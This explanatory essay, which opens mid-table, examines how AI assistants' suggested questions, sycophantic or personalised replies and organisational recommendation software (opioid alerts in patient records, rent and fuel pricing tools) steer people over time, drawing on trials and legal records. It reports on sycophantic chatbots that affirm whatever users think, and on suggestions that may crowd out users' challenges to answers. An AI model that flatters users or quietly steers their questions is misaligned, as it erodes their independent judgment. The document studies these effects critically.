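| *AIGQ* | A new generator of queries on Taobao's homepage | 30 days | 10% more attributed orders, 3.7% higher seven-day retention |

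These percentages are relative, so a 48 percent rise could mean going from about 2 clicks per 100 sets of suggestions to 3, or from about 20 to 30. Liu and colleagues withheld the actual rates as commercially sensitive. Both chatbot trials also compared one kind of suggestion with another, so they show that better training gets more clicks, but not what users would have asked without suggestions.

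The Taobao trial comes closest to showing a change in what people did, because it counted purchases. But a shopper who bought a kettle after clicking a suggestion might have searched for one herself without it.

ByteDance and Alibaba designed their studies to improve suggestions, and their main online measure was clicks within a single turn. Clicks cannot show whether users changed their views, or whether they were still asking about the suggested subjects the following week. Finding out would take a long randomised trial, as it would for personalised feeds. The trial would compare the questions that users with and without suggestions type on their own.

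The trials do show that small design choices matter. Yin and colleagues noticed that users clicked the first suggestion more often because of its position, so the order of the list partly determines which topic comes next. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of an assistant at the Chinese search company Baidu, found that training on predicted clicks could make suggestions less varied. One such method raised the click rate by 60 percent but lowered the suggestions' diversity score from 85.6 to 65.7. When Min and colleagues also rewarded diversity, the score recovered to 86.0 and the click rate rose by 70 percent. A company can therefore offer varied suggestions without losing clicks, whereas the randomness in Rossi's news app reduced them.

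The feedback loop in that news app can also occur with suggested questions. Users click on some suggestions, and the company trains the next version on those clicks. Yin and colleagues call this a "virtuous cycle" because better models produce better training data. But users can only click on questions the system shows them, so the clicks contain little information about subjects it never suggests.

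### How much of a history can begin with the system?

Suppose that whenever the office worker finishes a topic, the assistant suggests a question on a new one. She takes one suggestion in five and otherwise asks something of her own. Each suggestion she takes leads her to ask three more questions on the same topic.

On average, five such moments produce one suggested question, three further questions that follow from it, and four that she thought of herself. Half of her questions therefore began with the system. In a history of 100 questions, that is 50, although she clicked on only 12 or 13 suggestions. In general, if she takes a share p of the suggestions and each one she takes leads to m further questions, the share of her history that began with the system is p(1 + m)/(1 + pm).

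| Suggestions taken | No further questions | One further question each | Three further questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 in 5 | 40% | 57% | 73% |

The result depends on what "one in five" refers to. If the assistant made a suggestion after each of 100 answers and she took 20 of those suggestions, those 20 questions and the 60 that followed would make up 80 percent of her history. Better training would also raise the share. If a system like Alibaba's got 48 percent more clicks from her, the 50 percent in the table would rise to about 63 percent.

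Public figures for real users are scarce and hard to interpret. Shevelenko said that "forty percent of questions have a follow-up question", which might include follow-ups that users typed themselves. But Adweek's *Gen-AI Search Engine Perplexity Has a Plan to Sell Ads* reported that the related questions Perplexity suggests account for 40 percent of its queries. If Adweek was right, that share doesn't include any further questions the suggestions led to. Perplexity told advertisers that 46 percent of its US queries were follow-up questions, again without making clear whether users or Perplexity had thought of them.

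The share of questions that began with the system can also overstate or understate its influence. The office worker might have reached half of the suggested topics anyway, in which case only 25 of her 100 questions were on subjects she would otherwise have missed. And the assistant may have suggested a topic because she had mentioned it in May. But a count of clicks leaves out every question she typed because of a remark in an earlier answer.

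She is also an unusually heavy user. MediaCat cites OpenAI data suggesting that 80 percent of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, so for most users, half of the year's questions would be fewer than 500.

### Raising what the user has overlooked

People often go to an adviser because they do not know what to ask. When OpenAI launched Pulse, it argued that a chatbot that only answers questions is limited by what users know to ask for. It quoted a student who had been planning time off in Taiwan and said Pulse showed him train information he would never have looked for. The user with the recurring cough would have been better off if the assistant had asked how long it had lasted, even though asking would have given the assistant more influence over what she thought about.

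Some evidence suggests that questions from an assistant help people think about neglected subjects. *PreCare* (2025) tested a tool for advance care planning, in which people decide what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The 12 participants wrote an average of 358 words when AI assistants asked them questions and 88 words without them, though writing more does not necessarily lead to better decisions. All but one preferred the version with the assistants, and participants also favored it for exploring their values and for confidence in their decisions.

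A suggestion's value to the user depends on why the system makes it, and clicks measure that value poorly. A question about the sick pay in a new contract might matter a great deal to the office worker but get fewer clicks than one about what her colleagues earn.

Suggested questions might also displace questions that would have been a check on the assistant. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people were more likely to write a follow-up question when they disagreed with the AI's answer than when they agreed. If a user who doubts an answer sees three easy questions that assume it is correct, she may click one instead of objecting. The experiment did not test this, but a company could by comparing how often users challenge answers with and without suggestions.

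### Topics that never come up

It is much harder to notice what an assistant leaves out than what it raises. A transcript does not record questions nobody asked, and a user cannot rate a suggestion she never saw. Any answer omits almost every possible topic, so an omission is a fault only if there was reason to include the topic.

Reviewers therefore need a list of topics that should have come up. Liu and colleagues made one for their tests by having annotators write down what a user might need at each point in a conversation. The basic version's suggestions covered 27 percent of these needs, and the final version's covered 91 percent. The score is a useful measure of omission, but it doesn't account for needs that none of the annotators thought of.

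Rare topics are difficult to check even with a list. If a careful adviser would mention sick pay in one of every 100 answers about job adverts, and the assistant has not mentioned it in any of the office worker's 100, the omission could still be chance. Even the careful adviser would have a 37 percent chance of never mentioning it in 100 answers, and that chance would fall to 5 percent only after about 300. Pooling many users' answers would help, but if a developer checked 1,000 topics at the 5 percent level, about 50 would look suspicious by chance.

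Users could find some omissions by reading other sources, but few seem to do so when they get a ready-made answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked people's browsing in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in only 1 percent of visits to results pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary of search results.

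## What have studies over weeks and months found?

Researchers can study the effects of a series of answers by randomly giving groups of people different assistants, or taking assistants away from some of them, and then following everyone for a while. So far, most of these studies have lasted a few days or weeks, well short of the office worker's year. They have also focused more on loneliness, relationships and advice than on everyday beliefs such as whether a salary is fair.

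These studies report many of their results as an effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. If two groups differed by this much, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups were the same.

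### Assistants that take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. People in three of the groups each had twelve conversations with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed whatever the user thought, the neutral version set out several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging version looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. A fourth group got no assistant. For the conversations, the researchers chose personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, in which the user might be making a mistake and uncritical agreement could do some damage.

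Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned assistant and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller for users of the sycophantic version than for users of the neutral one (d = 0.19). By the end, the sycophantic group was almost as inclined to ask the AI as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference is about the same as one user in five giving a rating one point lower.

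Users of the sycophantic and neutral versions hardly differed on other outcomes. They spent the same amount of time with other people, felt about equally well understood by them, and scored the same on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the assistant affected how people felt about their social lives rather than how much they socialised.

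These results compare one chatbot with another. The group without an assistant filled in only the first and last surveys, so the weekly ratings have no baseline. Without one, it is unclear whether sycophantic conversations made people less satisfied with their social lives or neutral ones made them more satisfied. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, though the researchers registered it in advance.

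The assistants in this trial had no memory of earlier conversations, so they could not gradually adapt to their users as an assistant with memory might. Any cumulative effect had to come from changes in the users. People did feel better understood by the AI as the weeks went on, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. But the shift in whom they would ask for advice appeared early and then stayed at about the same level.

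A single conversation can have an effect of similar size. In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one sycophantic conversation, people expected to need more effort to make themselves understood by a friend, partner or relative (d = 0.18). The three-week trial measured different outcomes, so the similar effect sizes do not show that eleven more conversations add nothing. Still, the result shows that an effect measured after three weeks could have developed sooner.

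### Assistants that know the user

In *Tailored to you*, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 participants talk to an AI assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the assistant had no personal information about the user. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long survey the user had filled in beforehand.

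On the first day, both personalised versions made people less willing to take the assistant's advice (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the survey profile). The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the effect. Willingness then rose in all three groups, fastest in the survey group, which had made up about half of its initial deficit by the fifth day. A one-day test would have suggested that personalisation reduces an assistant's influence, but the trend over the week suggested the opposite.

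Closeness to the assistant rose by 0.15 points a day, at about the same rate whether or not the assistant knew anything about the user. Akbulut and colleagues also asked people before and after the five days how comfortable they were seeking advice from various sources. Comfort with asking friends, acquaintances and experts fell among users of the unpersonalised version and the version with memory, but not among users of the survey version. The researchers suggest that an assistant that draws on a survey seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person.

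All three groups used an AI, so the trial cannot show how comfort and closeness would have changed without one. Answering the same questions every day may have affected the answers. About 10 percent of those who completed the first session did not complete the fifth, and people who disliked the assistant may have been more likely to leave.

### Two weeks without AI

The most direct evidence on everyday use comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied 625 ChatGPT users as they gave up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. These users are the closest match to the office worker. About 84 percent said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from any other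 device.

The results below show how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference after giving up AI for two weeks |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14, but not statistically significant |
| Emotional state and general well-being | No clear difference |
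| Time spent working | No clear difference |

People became a little less lonely and saw others a little more often when they could not use AI, even though few had used it mainly for company. The effect was far from universal. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5 percent of the answers described an improvement, 42.3 percent little or no change, and 8.8 percent a mixed or worse experience.

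This is compatible with the finding that sycophantic AI did not change how much time people spent with others. Ibrahim's study compared two assistants that people used equally often, so it would show no difference if both displaced the same amount of human contact. Zhao's trial could detect that displacement because it compared using AI with not using it.

Two weeks after the trial ended, when everyone could use AI again, the group that had abstained for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Two weeks may have been long enough to start new habits, such as asking a colleague for ideas, or some people may have continued to avoid AI. The two-week group said they were using AI less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that about half of all participants shared showed no clear difference. Only 442 of the original 625 participants answered the follow-up survey.

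There are other reasons for caution. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, and those who expected to socialise more during the two weeks may have made an effort to do so. They had all agreed to abstain for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who relied on AI most. In the one-day group, 26 percent dropped out, compared with 14 percent in the two-week group, although correcting for this gave similar results. About a fifth of those who stayed to the end in the two-week group had used AI at some point when they were supposed to abstain, so the measured effect may be smaller than the real one.

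Some of the changes grew during the fortnight, including the two-week group's lead in the number of people they interacted with each day and the difference in time spent socialising. People's social lives therefore kept adjusting after they gave up AI, but this doesn't show that the effect of AI had built up at the same pace while they were using it.

Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. This is a better clue about whether influence builds up. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more. That would be cumulative influence of the kind the office worker might experience. However, the researchers could not randomly assign who opened an account in 2023, and early users may differ from later ones in many other ways.

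### Giving people a chatbot

Other researchers have instead given people a chatbot to use. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week with a control group that only reported how lonely they felt, and found that the chatbot reduced loneliness. In the chatbot group, 23 percent of people dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the control group, but the researchers say this did not affect the result.

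Using a chatbot and giving one up can both make people less lonely, and differences between the studies may explain why. The week-long trial measured how lonely people felt that day, and its chatbot was there to keep them company. Zhao's participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks that might otherwise have led them to talk to someone. A person could feel better after a pleasant evening conversation with a chatbot and still call her sister less often over a year of asking it for recipes.

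The benefit did not clearly show up over a longer period. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, they could easily have missed an effect as small as those Ibrahim and Zhao found.

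They also found that users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with friends and family. The measure counted both helpful and harmful effects. It also relied on users' own judgment, and people who see a chatbot as humanlike may simply be more inclined to believe that it has affected their lives.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, is the largest month-long trial of new chatbot use. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 per person per day. The researchers varied whether people typed or used one of two kinds of voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic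 use.

In the current version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had, but this is weaker evidence because people who were already lonely may have chosen to use it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether having one at all made a difference.

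### Advice people act on

These trials provide little evidence about what people do with the answers. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

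In the groups that discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the hobbies group. Giving the assistant information about the user raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Even among people who rated their problem as very serious, 62 percent reported acting on the advice. The figure was 65 percent for career advice and 73 percent for health advice.

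People who discussed a problem with an AI system reported lower well-being right after the conversation than people who discussed hobbies. A few weeks later, there was no difference between the two groups. The conversation may still have helped with the problem itself. For example, it could lead someone to get a worrying mole checked without making them happier.

The results do not show that the assistant changed what three-quarters of these people did, because some had probably meant to take more walks or talk to their manager anyway, and the results rely on their own reports. The hobbies group is also a demanding baseline, because it too was getting suggestions from GPT-4o and mostly following them. To measure the assistant's influence compared with no answer, the researchers would have needed to ask people who had the same kinds of problems but no conversation what they did about them.

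### Political views a month later

Studies of political views also typically use a single conversation, but they measure attitudes again afterwards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had UK adults discuss a political statement, for nine minutes on average, with an AI that tried to persuade them. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, a difference of 2.94 percentage points. This implies that a conversation moved agreement with the statement by about 10 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained, which would be about 4 points.

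This is one of the few measurements of how fast an AI's influence on opinion fades, so it can help estimate how small shifts add up. The office worker got 300 answers about pay over the year, each of which raised her confidence that she is underpaid by 0.01 in log-odds. If 40 percent of each shift were left after a month, 16 percent after two months and so on, her confidence would level off at about 57 percent. But the measurement also fits a pattern in which 60 percent of each shift disappears within weeks and the rest is permanent. Her confidence would then reach about 77 percent by the end of the year and keep rising. One follow-up after a month isn't enough to tell which pattern is right, and nobody knows whether opinions about pay fade at the same rate as opinions about politics.

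Some effects also grow over time. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people used an AI to practise political argument. Those who defended their own side against the AI immediately showed more empathy for the other side. Among those who had to argue against their own side, the researchers describe a possible "sleeper effect", a delayed change in attitude. They suggest that the AI's eloquent defence of these people's real views held back the change at first, and that people then forgot the AI's arguments sooner than the ones they had come up with themselves. The group without AI was too small to be a reliable baseline over time.

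*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison. Democrats talked for five minutes either to a chatbot playing a typical Republican or to one that debated whether cats or dogs are better. They rated their warmth towards Republicans before the conversation, just after it and a week later. Because both groups talked to the same model for the same time, the design separates the effect of the topic from the effect of chatting with a polite chatbot. Like the persuasion study, it can measure how long the effect of one conversation lasts, but not the effect of many conversations.

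### What people's own chat histories show

Chat histories cover much longer periods than any of these trials. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a tool for *LLMs as Oracles* that lets people donate their histories without giving up their privacy. They analysed about 140,000 messages from 52 people, an average of roughly 2,700 each, which is more than a third of the office worker's yearly total.

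The researchers wanted to know how often people treat a chatbot as an oracle, meaning an authority on personal questions that have no single correct answer. They distinguished four ways people do this and paired each with a way of getting help that leaves the judgment to the user. The examples here are invented.

| What the user hands over | As an oracle | As an aid |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | "What did my manager mean by that?" | "What are some possible reasons for a remark like that?" |
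| Moral judgment | "Was I wrong to say no?" | "How might each of us see this?" |
| Decision | "Should I take the job?" | "What should I weigh up before deciding?" |
| Personal writing | "Write my resignation letter." | "Is this draft clear?" |

A language model sorted the messages into these types. The researchers told it to be cautious, so a message that only described the user's feelings, for example, did not count as a request for a judgment.

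Cheng and colleagues found that oracle use increased over time, both in the donated histories and in 68,000 messages from public collections covering 2023 to 2026. It was also more common among younger people. The public collections could show an increase because different people were using chatbots by 2026. The donated histories are more informative because they follow the same people, but they come from 52 volunteers, a small and probably unusual group.

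The increase alone does not show that the answers caused it. People may ask a chatbot for more decisions because the models have improved, because their friends do it, or because they have reached an age when they have more decisions to make. But the researchers also analysed 95,000 messages from 1,015 people in a longitudinal study of sycophantic AI. People asked more oracle questions of models that tended to take a particular perspective than of models that did not. This is some evidence for a feedback loop, in which an assistant that gives verdicts leads its users to ask for more.

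People underestimated how much they used chatbots in this way. When they saw the tool's report on their own histories, many were surprised and unhappy, and some said they intended to do it less. The office worker would probably find it just as hard to say in how many of her 7,300 questions she had asked the assistant to decide something for her.

Self-reports and records also disagreed in some of the trials. In *Tailored to you*, users whose assistant had memory did not report telling it more about themselves than other users told theirs, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, a six-week trial of three exercise-coaching chatbots, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that people struggled to tell the more empathetic versions from the less empathetic ones, but their step counts rose more with the more empathetic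 versions. Only 13 people took part, too few to conclude much about empathy, but the trial suggests that users may not notice a difference in style that affects what they do.

### Do the effects grow?

| Study | Length of exposure | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | One conversation | Political attitudes | 36–42% of the initial shift left after a month |
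| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation | Following advice | 16 points higher than in the hobbies group |
| *Tailored to you* | 5 days | Closeness to the assistant | d = 0.19 per day |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 7 days | Loneliness | Lower with the chatbot |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI | Loneliness | 0.10 standard deviations lower, and 0.16 lower two weeks later |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Preferred source of advice | d = 0.19 towards the sycophantic AI |
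| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Social health | No clear effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Loneliness, social contact, dependence, problematic use | No clear effect of the version used |

Longer trials did not find larger effects, but this is weak evidence about whether influence accumulates, because the trials measured different things against different baselines. Even the two values of 0.19 in the table are not equivalent. Ibrahim and colleagues divided the change by the variation between people, while *Tailored to you* divided it by the variation that remained after removing differences between people. The second divisor is smaller, so it makes the same change look bigger.

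In the trials, some effects grew over time and others did not. People shifted early towards asking a sycophantic AI for advice, but this shift did not clearly grow. With repeated use, people felt closer to the assistant and more understood by it, and over five days they became more willing to follow its advice. When people gave up AI, their social contact changed increasingly over the next two weeks. Persuasion had an immediate effect that mostly wore off.

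The growth is therefore more in people's relationship with the assistant than in their opinions about the world. That relationship could affect their opinions later, since someone who feels close to an assistant and is used to taking its advice may give each new answer more weight. None of these trials followed people long enough to see whether that happens. A direct test would randomly assign people to five or fifty conversations with an assistant, then compare what they believe and do.

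Extending the early trends in a straight line would be a mistake. In *Tailored to you*, closeness rose by 0.15 points a day. At that rate it would rise by about 55 points in a year, far past the end of the questionnaire's scale. It must level off at some point, but five days are too few to show where. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave open whether the effects they found after three weeks would strengthen or level off over months or years of use.

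## How do routine recommendations steer firms and public bodies?

Organisations get far more recommendations than any one person does, and often make them easier to accept than to reject. The purchasing department that asks an assistant about suppliers may also use software that suggests how much to order. A buyer can accept the suggested amount with one click and blame the software if it turns out to be wrong. To change it, she has to work out a better figure, type in a reason, and perhaps defend her choice to a manager if it goes wrong.

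Organisations also have checks that individuals lack, such as second signatures and committees, but these work best when people judge independently. Suppose three buyers assess a supplier and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time. If all three repeat the same assistant's view, the file will still contain three opinions, but the majority will be right only as often as the assistant is.

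The person who accepts a recommendation often doesn't bear its consequences. Tenants pay the rents that a property manager approves, and patients take the drugs that a doctor prescribes.

### Ten thousand orders

Suppose a department's purchasing software makes 10,000 suggestions a year for orders that should average $1,000. Each suggestion is 1 percent too high, and buyers accept 85 percent of them. That makes 8,500 orders $10 too large, so the department overspends by $85,000, or 0.85 percent of its $10 million budget. If each error were equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors would typically add up to only about $920.

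The buyers are behaving sensibly, because if checking an order takes 20 minutes and a buyer's time costs $40 an hour, she would spend about $13 to save $10. The manager could detect the 1 percent slant more cheaply by having buyers choose the amounts for 900 random orders before they see the suggestions. If the gaps between buyers and software have a standard deviation of 10 percent, the average gap would be accurate to about a third of a percentage point. That is precise enough to reveal the slant, and it would cost about $12,000 in buyers' time.

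The total can grow much larger if the software learns from past orders. Suppose that each month it takes the previous month's average order and suggests 1 percent more. Buyers who override it still know the right amount and order $1,000. The average order x, in dollars, then follows

x(t+1) = 0.85 · 1.01 · x(t) + 0.15 · 1,000,

which levels off at about $1,060. The acceptance rate now matters far more than it did without feedback.

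| Suggestions accepted | Overspending without feedback | Where overspending levels off with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| 85% | 0.85% | 6% |
| 95% | 0.95% | 23% |
| 100% | 1% | Never |

The overrides limit how much orders grow, playing much the same role as the reader's initial opinion in the model of the news app. But this works only while buyers remember what a sensible order looks like. After years of accepting suggestions, they may treat last month's average as normal. Overriding a suggestion then only avoids that month's 1 percent increase, and the average order grows by 0.85 percent a month without limit. It would be 10.7 percent too high after one year and 22.5 percent too high after two. The acceptance rate would stay at 85 percent, so a manager who monitored only that rate would not notice that buyers had lost the skill to correct the software.

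### Opioid alerts in patient records

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patient records and charged drug companies for alerts in it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, a maker of extended-release opioids ("Pharma Co. X") agreed to pay almost $960,000 for a set of pain alerts and a related analysis.

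There were three alerts, and a doctor's response to one could trigger the next. The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score. If a patient had two scores of at least 4 out of 10 within three months, the second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain. The third appeared after repeated high scores, or after a completed questionnaire from a patient with chronic pain. It prompted the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of options.

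The menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, on an equal footing with options such as physical therapy and milder painkillers. All of these are real pain treatments, so a reviewer who checked only for false statements might have found nothing wrong. But the drug company's marketing staff had asked for extended-release opioids to be included. New federal guidelines advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and, if they did prescribe opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. The people designing the alerts reviewed this advice and left it out. The two companies had also discussed an alert to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse but did not pursue it.

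The alerts ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. By the end of November 2016 they had reached 97,000 healthcare providers. If that number stayed the same, the average provider saw about 2,400 alerts.

The U.S. Department of Justice does not report how often doctors followed the alerts. Practice Fusion had estimated in advance that the alerts would bring the drug company sponsoring them 2,777 more patients, or one for every 83,000 alerts, and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. The drug company would therefore still have made a large profit if doctors had ignored nearly all of the alerts.

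Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, but the document does not say how much higher. Some of the difference may have other causes, because doctors who treat more patients in pain would see more alerts and probably prescribe more opioids anyway. Even so, Practice Fusion agreed that the alerts led to additional prescriptions of the sponsor's drugs. Federal health programmes paid for some of the sponsor's opioids, so the alerts also affected public spending.

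Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Practice Fusion's admissions did not bind Pharma Co. X.

### Rent recommendations

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the federal government sued it for allegedly helping competing landlords align their prices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which also sets out the terms of a settlement, the government alleged that RealPage used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors, and that some features of the software tended to push rents up.

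One of these features was a one-sided limit. According to the government, the software would not recommend a rent below a certain floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling. Such a limit can raise the average recommendation. As a hypothetical example, suppose that without limits the recommendations are equally likely to be 8 percent too low, exactly right or 8 percent too high, so the average is right. If the software cannot go more than 5 percent too low, the average error becomes (−5 + 0 + 8)/3, or 1 percent too high. Also preventing it from going more than 5 percent too high would bring the average error back to zero. The settlement requires RealPage to treat increases and decreases symmetrically and to let each landlord set the size of the limits.

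Other terms bar RealPage from stopping landlords from overriding a recommendation, making it harder to do so, or rewarding them for accepting. Each landlord that uses automatic acceptance must choose its own settings. Landlords can still accept large numbers of recommendations without looking at them.

Firms that share settings could make many similar decisions at once. In its case against six large landlords, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that one of them, Greystar, gave a competitor its standard settings for automatically accepting RealPage's recommendations, including daily and weekly limits and the days on which Greystar used the feature. The department also alleged that executives from two landlords took part in a discussion of how often users accepted the recommendations.

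RealPage's settlement with the DOJ did not require it to admit wrongdoing. Dixon (2026) reported in May, in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, that a federal judge had approved the settlement. North Carolina's case was still active at the time, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and many landlords. Angeion Group's settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a $359,925,000 fund for renters. It also states that the settling defendants deny all the allegations and that the court has not decided who is right. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court has since approved the settlements as fair, but approval is not a finding that the defendants broke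 the law.

### What did the software do to rents?

The best evidence on rents comes from *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), which compares apartment buildings with and without pricing software from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and filled more of their apartments than similar buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. So at least part of the software's effect was to help landlords respond faster to the market.

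Calder-Wang and Kim also looked for signs of coordination. A landlord who raises the rent normally loses some tenants to the building next door. Software that maximised the two buildings' joint profits would count those tenants as a gain for the neighbour, so it would recommend higher rents. The researchers modelled how renters choose between apartments and calculated the costs that landlords would need to have under competition and under joint profit maximisation. They then tested which set of costs was less related to factors that should affect only demand. Joint profit maximisation fitted better for landlords using the same software, but they found no significant sign of coordination between users of different software.

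Estimates of how much this added to rents vary widely.

| Source | Extra rent per apartment per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, paper of 18 February 2026 | $25 | About $1.5 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, slides of 24 February 2026 | $53 | About $2.7 billion, calculated from their figures |
| White House economists, December 2024 | $70 | More than $3.8 billion in 2023 |

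Calder-Wang and Kim's slides from a Federal Trade Commission conference give more than twice the figure in their paper, although the two are dated six days apart and both refer to about 4.2 million apartments. The paper's yearly total is also slightly higher than its monthly figure implies, since $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments is $1.26 billion a year. The highest estimate comes from the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), as reported in NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

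Even the lower estimates could matter a great deal in total but be hard to notice in one tenant's rent. The average rent in the ten cities that Calder-Wang and Kim used for their demand model was $1,431 a month. An extra $25 is 1.7 percent of that, and $53 is 3.7 percent.

All three estimates compare coordinated rents with what users of the software would charge if they competed, not with what they would charge without the software. By the second comparison, the software lowered rents during the recession, when buildings that used it charged less than buildings that didn't.

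None of these estimates comes from observing what managers did with individual recommendations. Calder-Wang and Kim knew which management companies used the software and what rents their buildings charged, but not how often staff accepted the recommended figure. They also say they cannot explain how the apparent coordination arises or judge whether it was legal.

### Fuel prices in Germany

The German petrol market shows that recommendations can have an effect together that they don't have separately. Pricing software became widely available to petrol stations there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had adopted it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available.

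Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions made by brand headquarters rather than individual stations. A working-paper version of the study by Assad and her co-authors found that adoption raised profit margins by 9 percent at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without them.

In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the pricing software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. A station that earned 10 cents a litre before would then earn 12.8 cents. A station that tested the software while its competitor still set prices by hand would have found no effect on margins.

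This is a problem for any trial inside a single organisation. A purchasing department could compare its buyers with and without an assistant and find little difference, yet prices might change once its suppliers and competitors used assistants too. The German study is also limited, because it infers adoption from prices and measures margins without showing how often station managers rejected a suggested price.

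### Does overriding help?

Overriding a small share of recommendations helps little unless staff can tell which ones are wrong. In the example of the 10,000 orders, every suggestion is slightly too high, so there are no especially bad ones to look for. If 1,000 suggestions were 10 percent too high and the other 9,000 were right, the average error would still be 1 percent, but buyers who could recognise the bad suggestions would eliminate the overspending by overriding only one in ten. Overriding 15 percent at random would eliminate only about 15 percent of it.

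Whether an override is good also depends on whom it is meant to help. During the recession, a property manager who rejected the software's recommendation to cut rent would probably have had more empty apartments, and her tenants would have paid more. During the recovery, rejecting a recommended increase would have helped tenants but might have cost the landlord money. We can't tell whether managers' overrides were good on average, because the rent studies don't compare the recommendations managers accepted with those they rejected.

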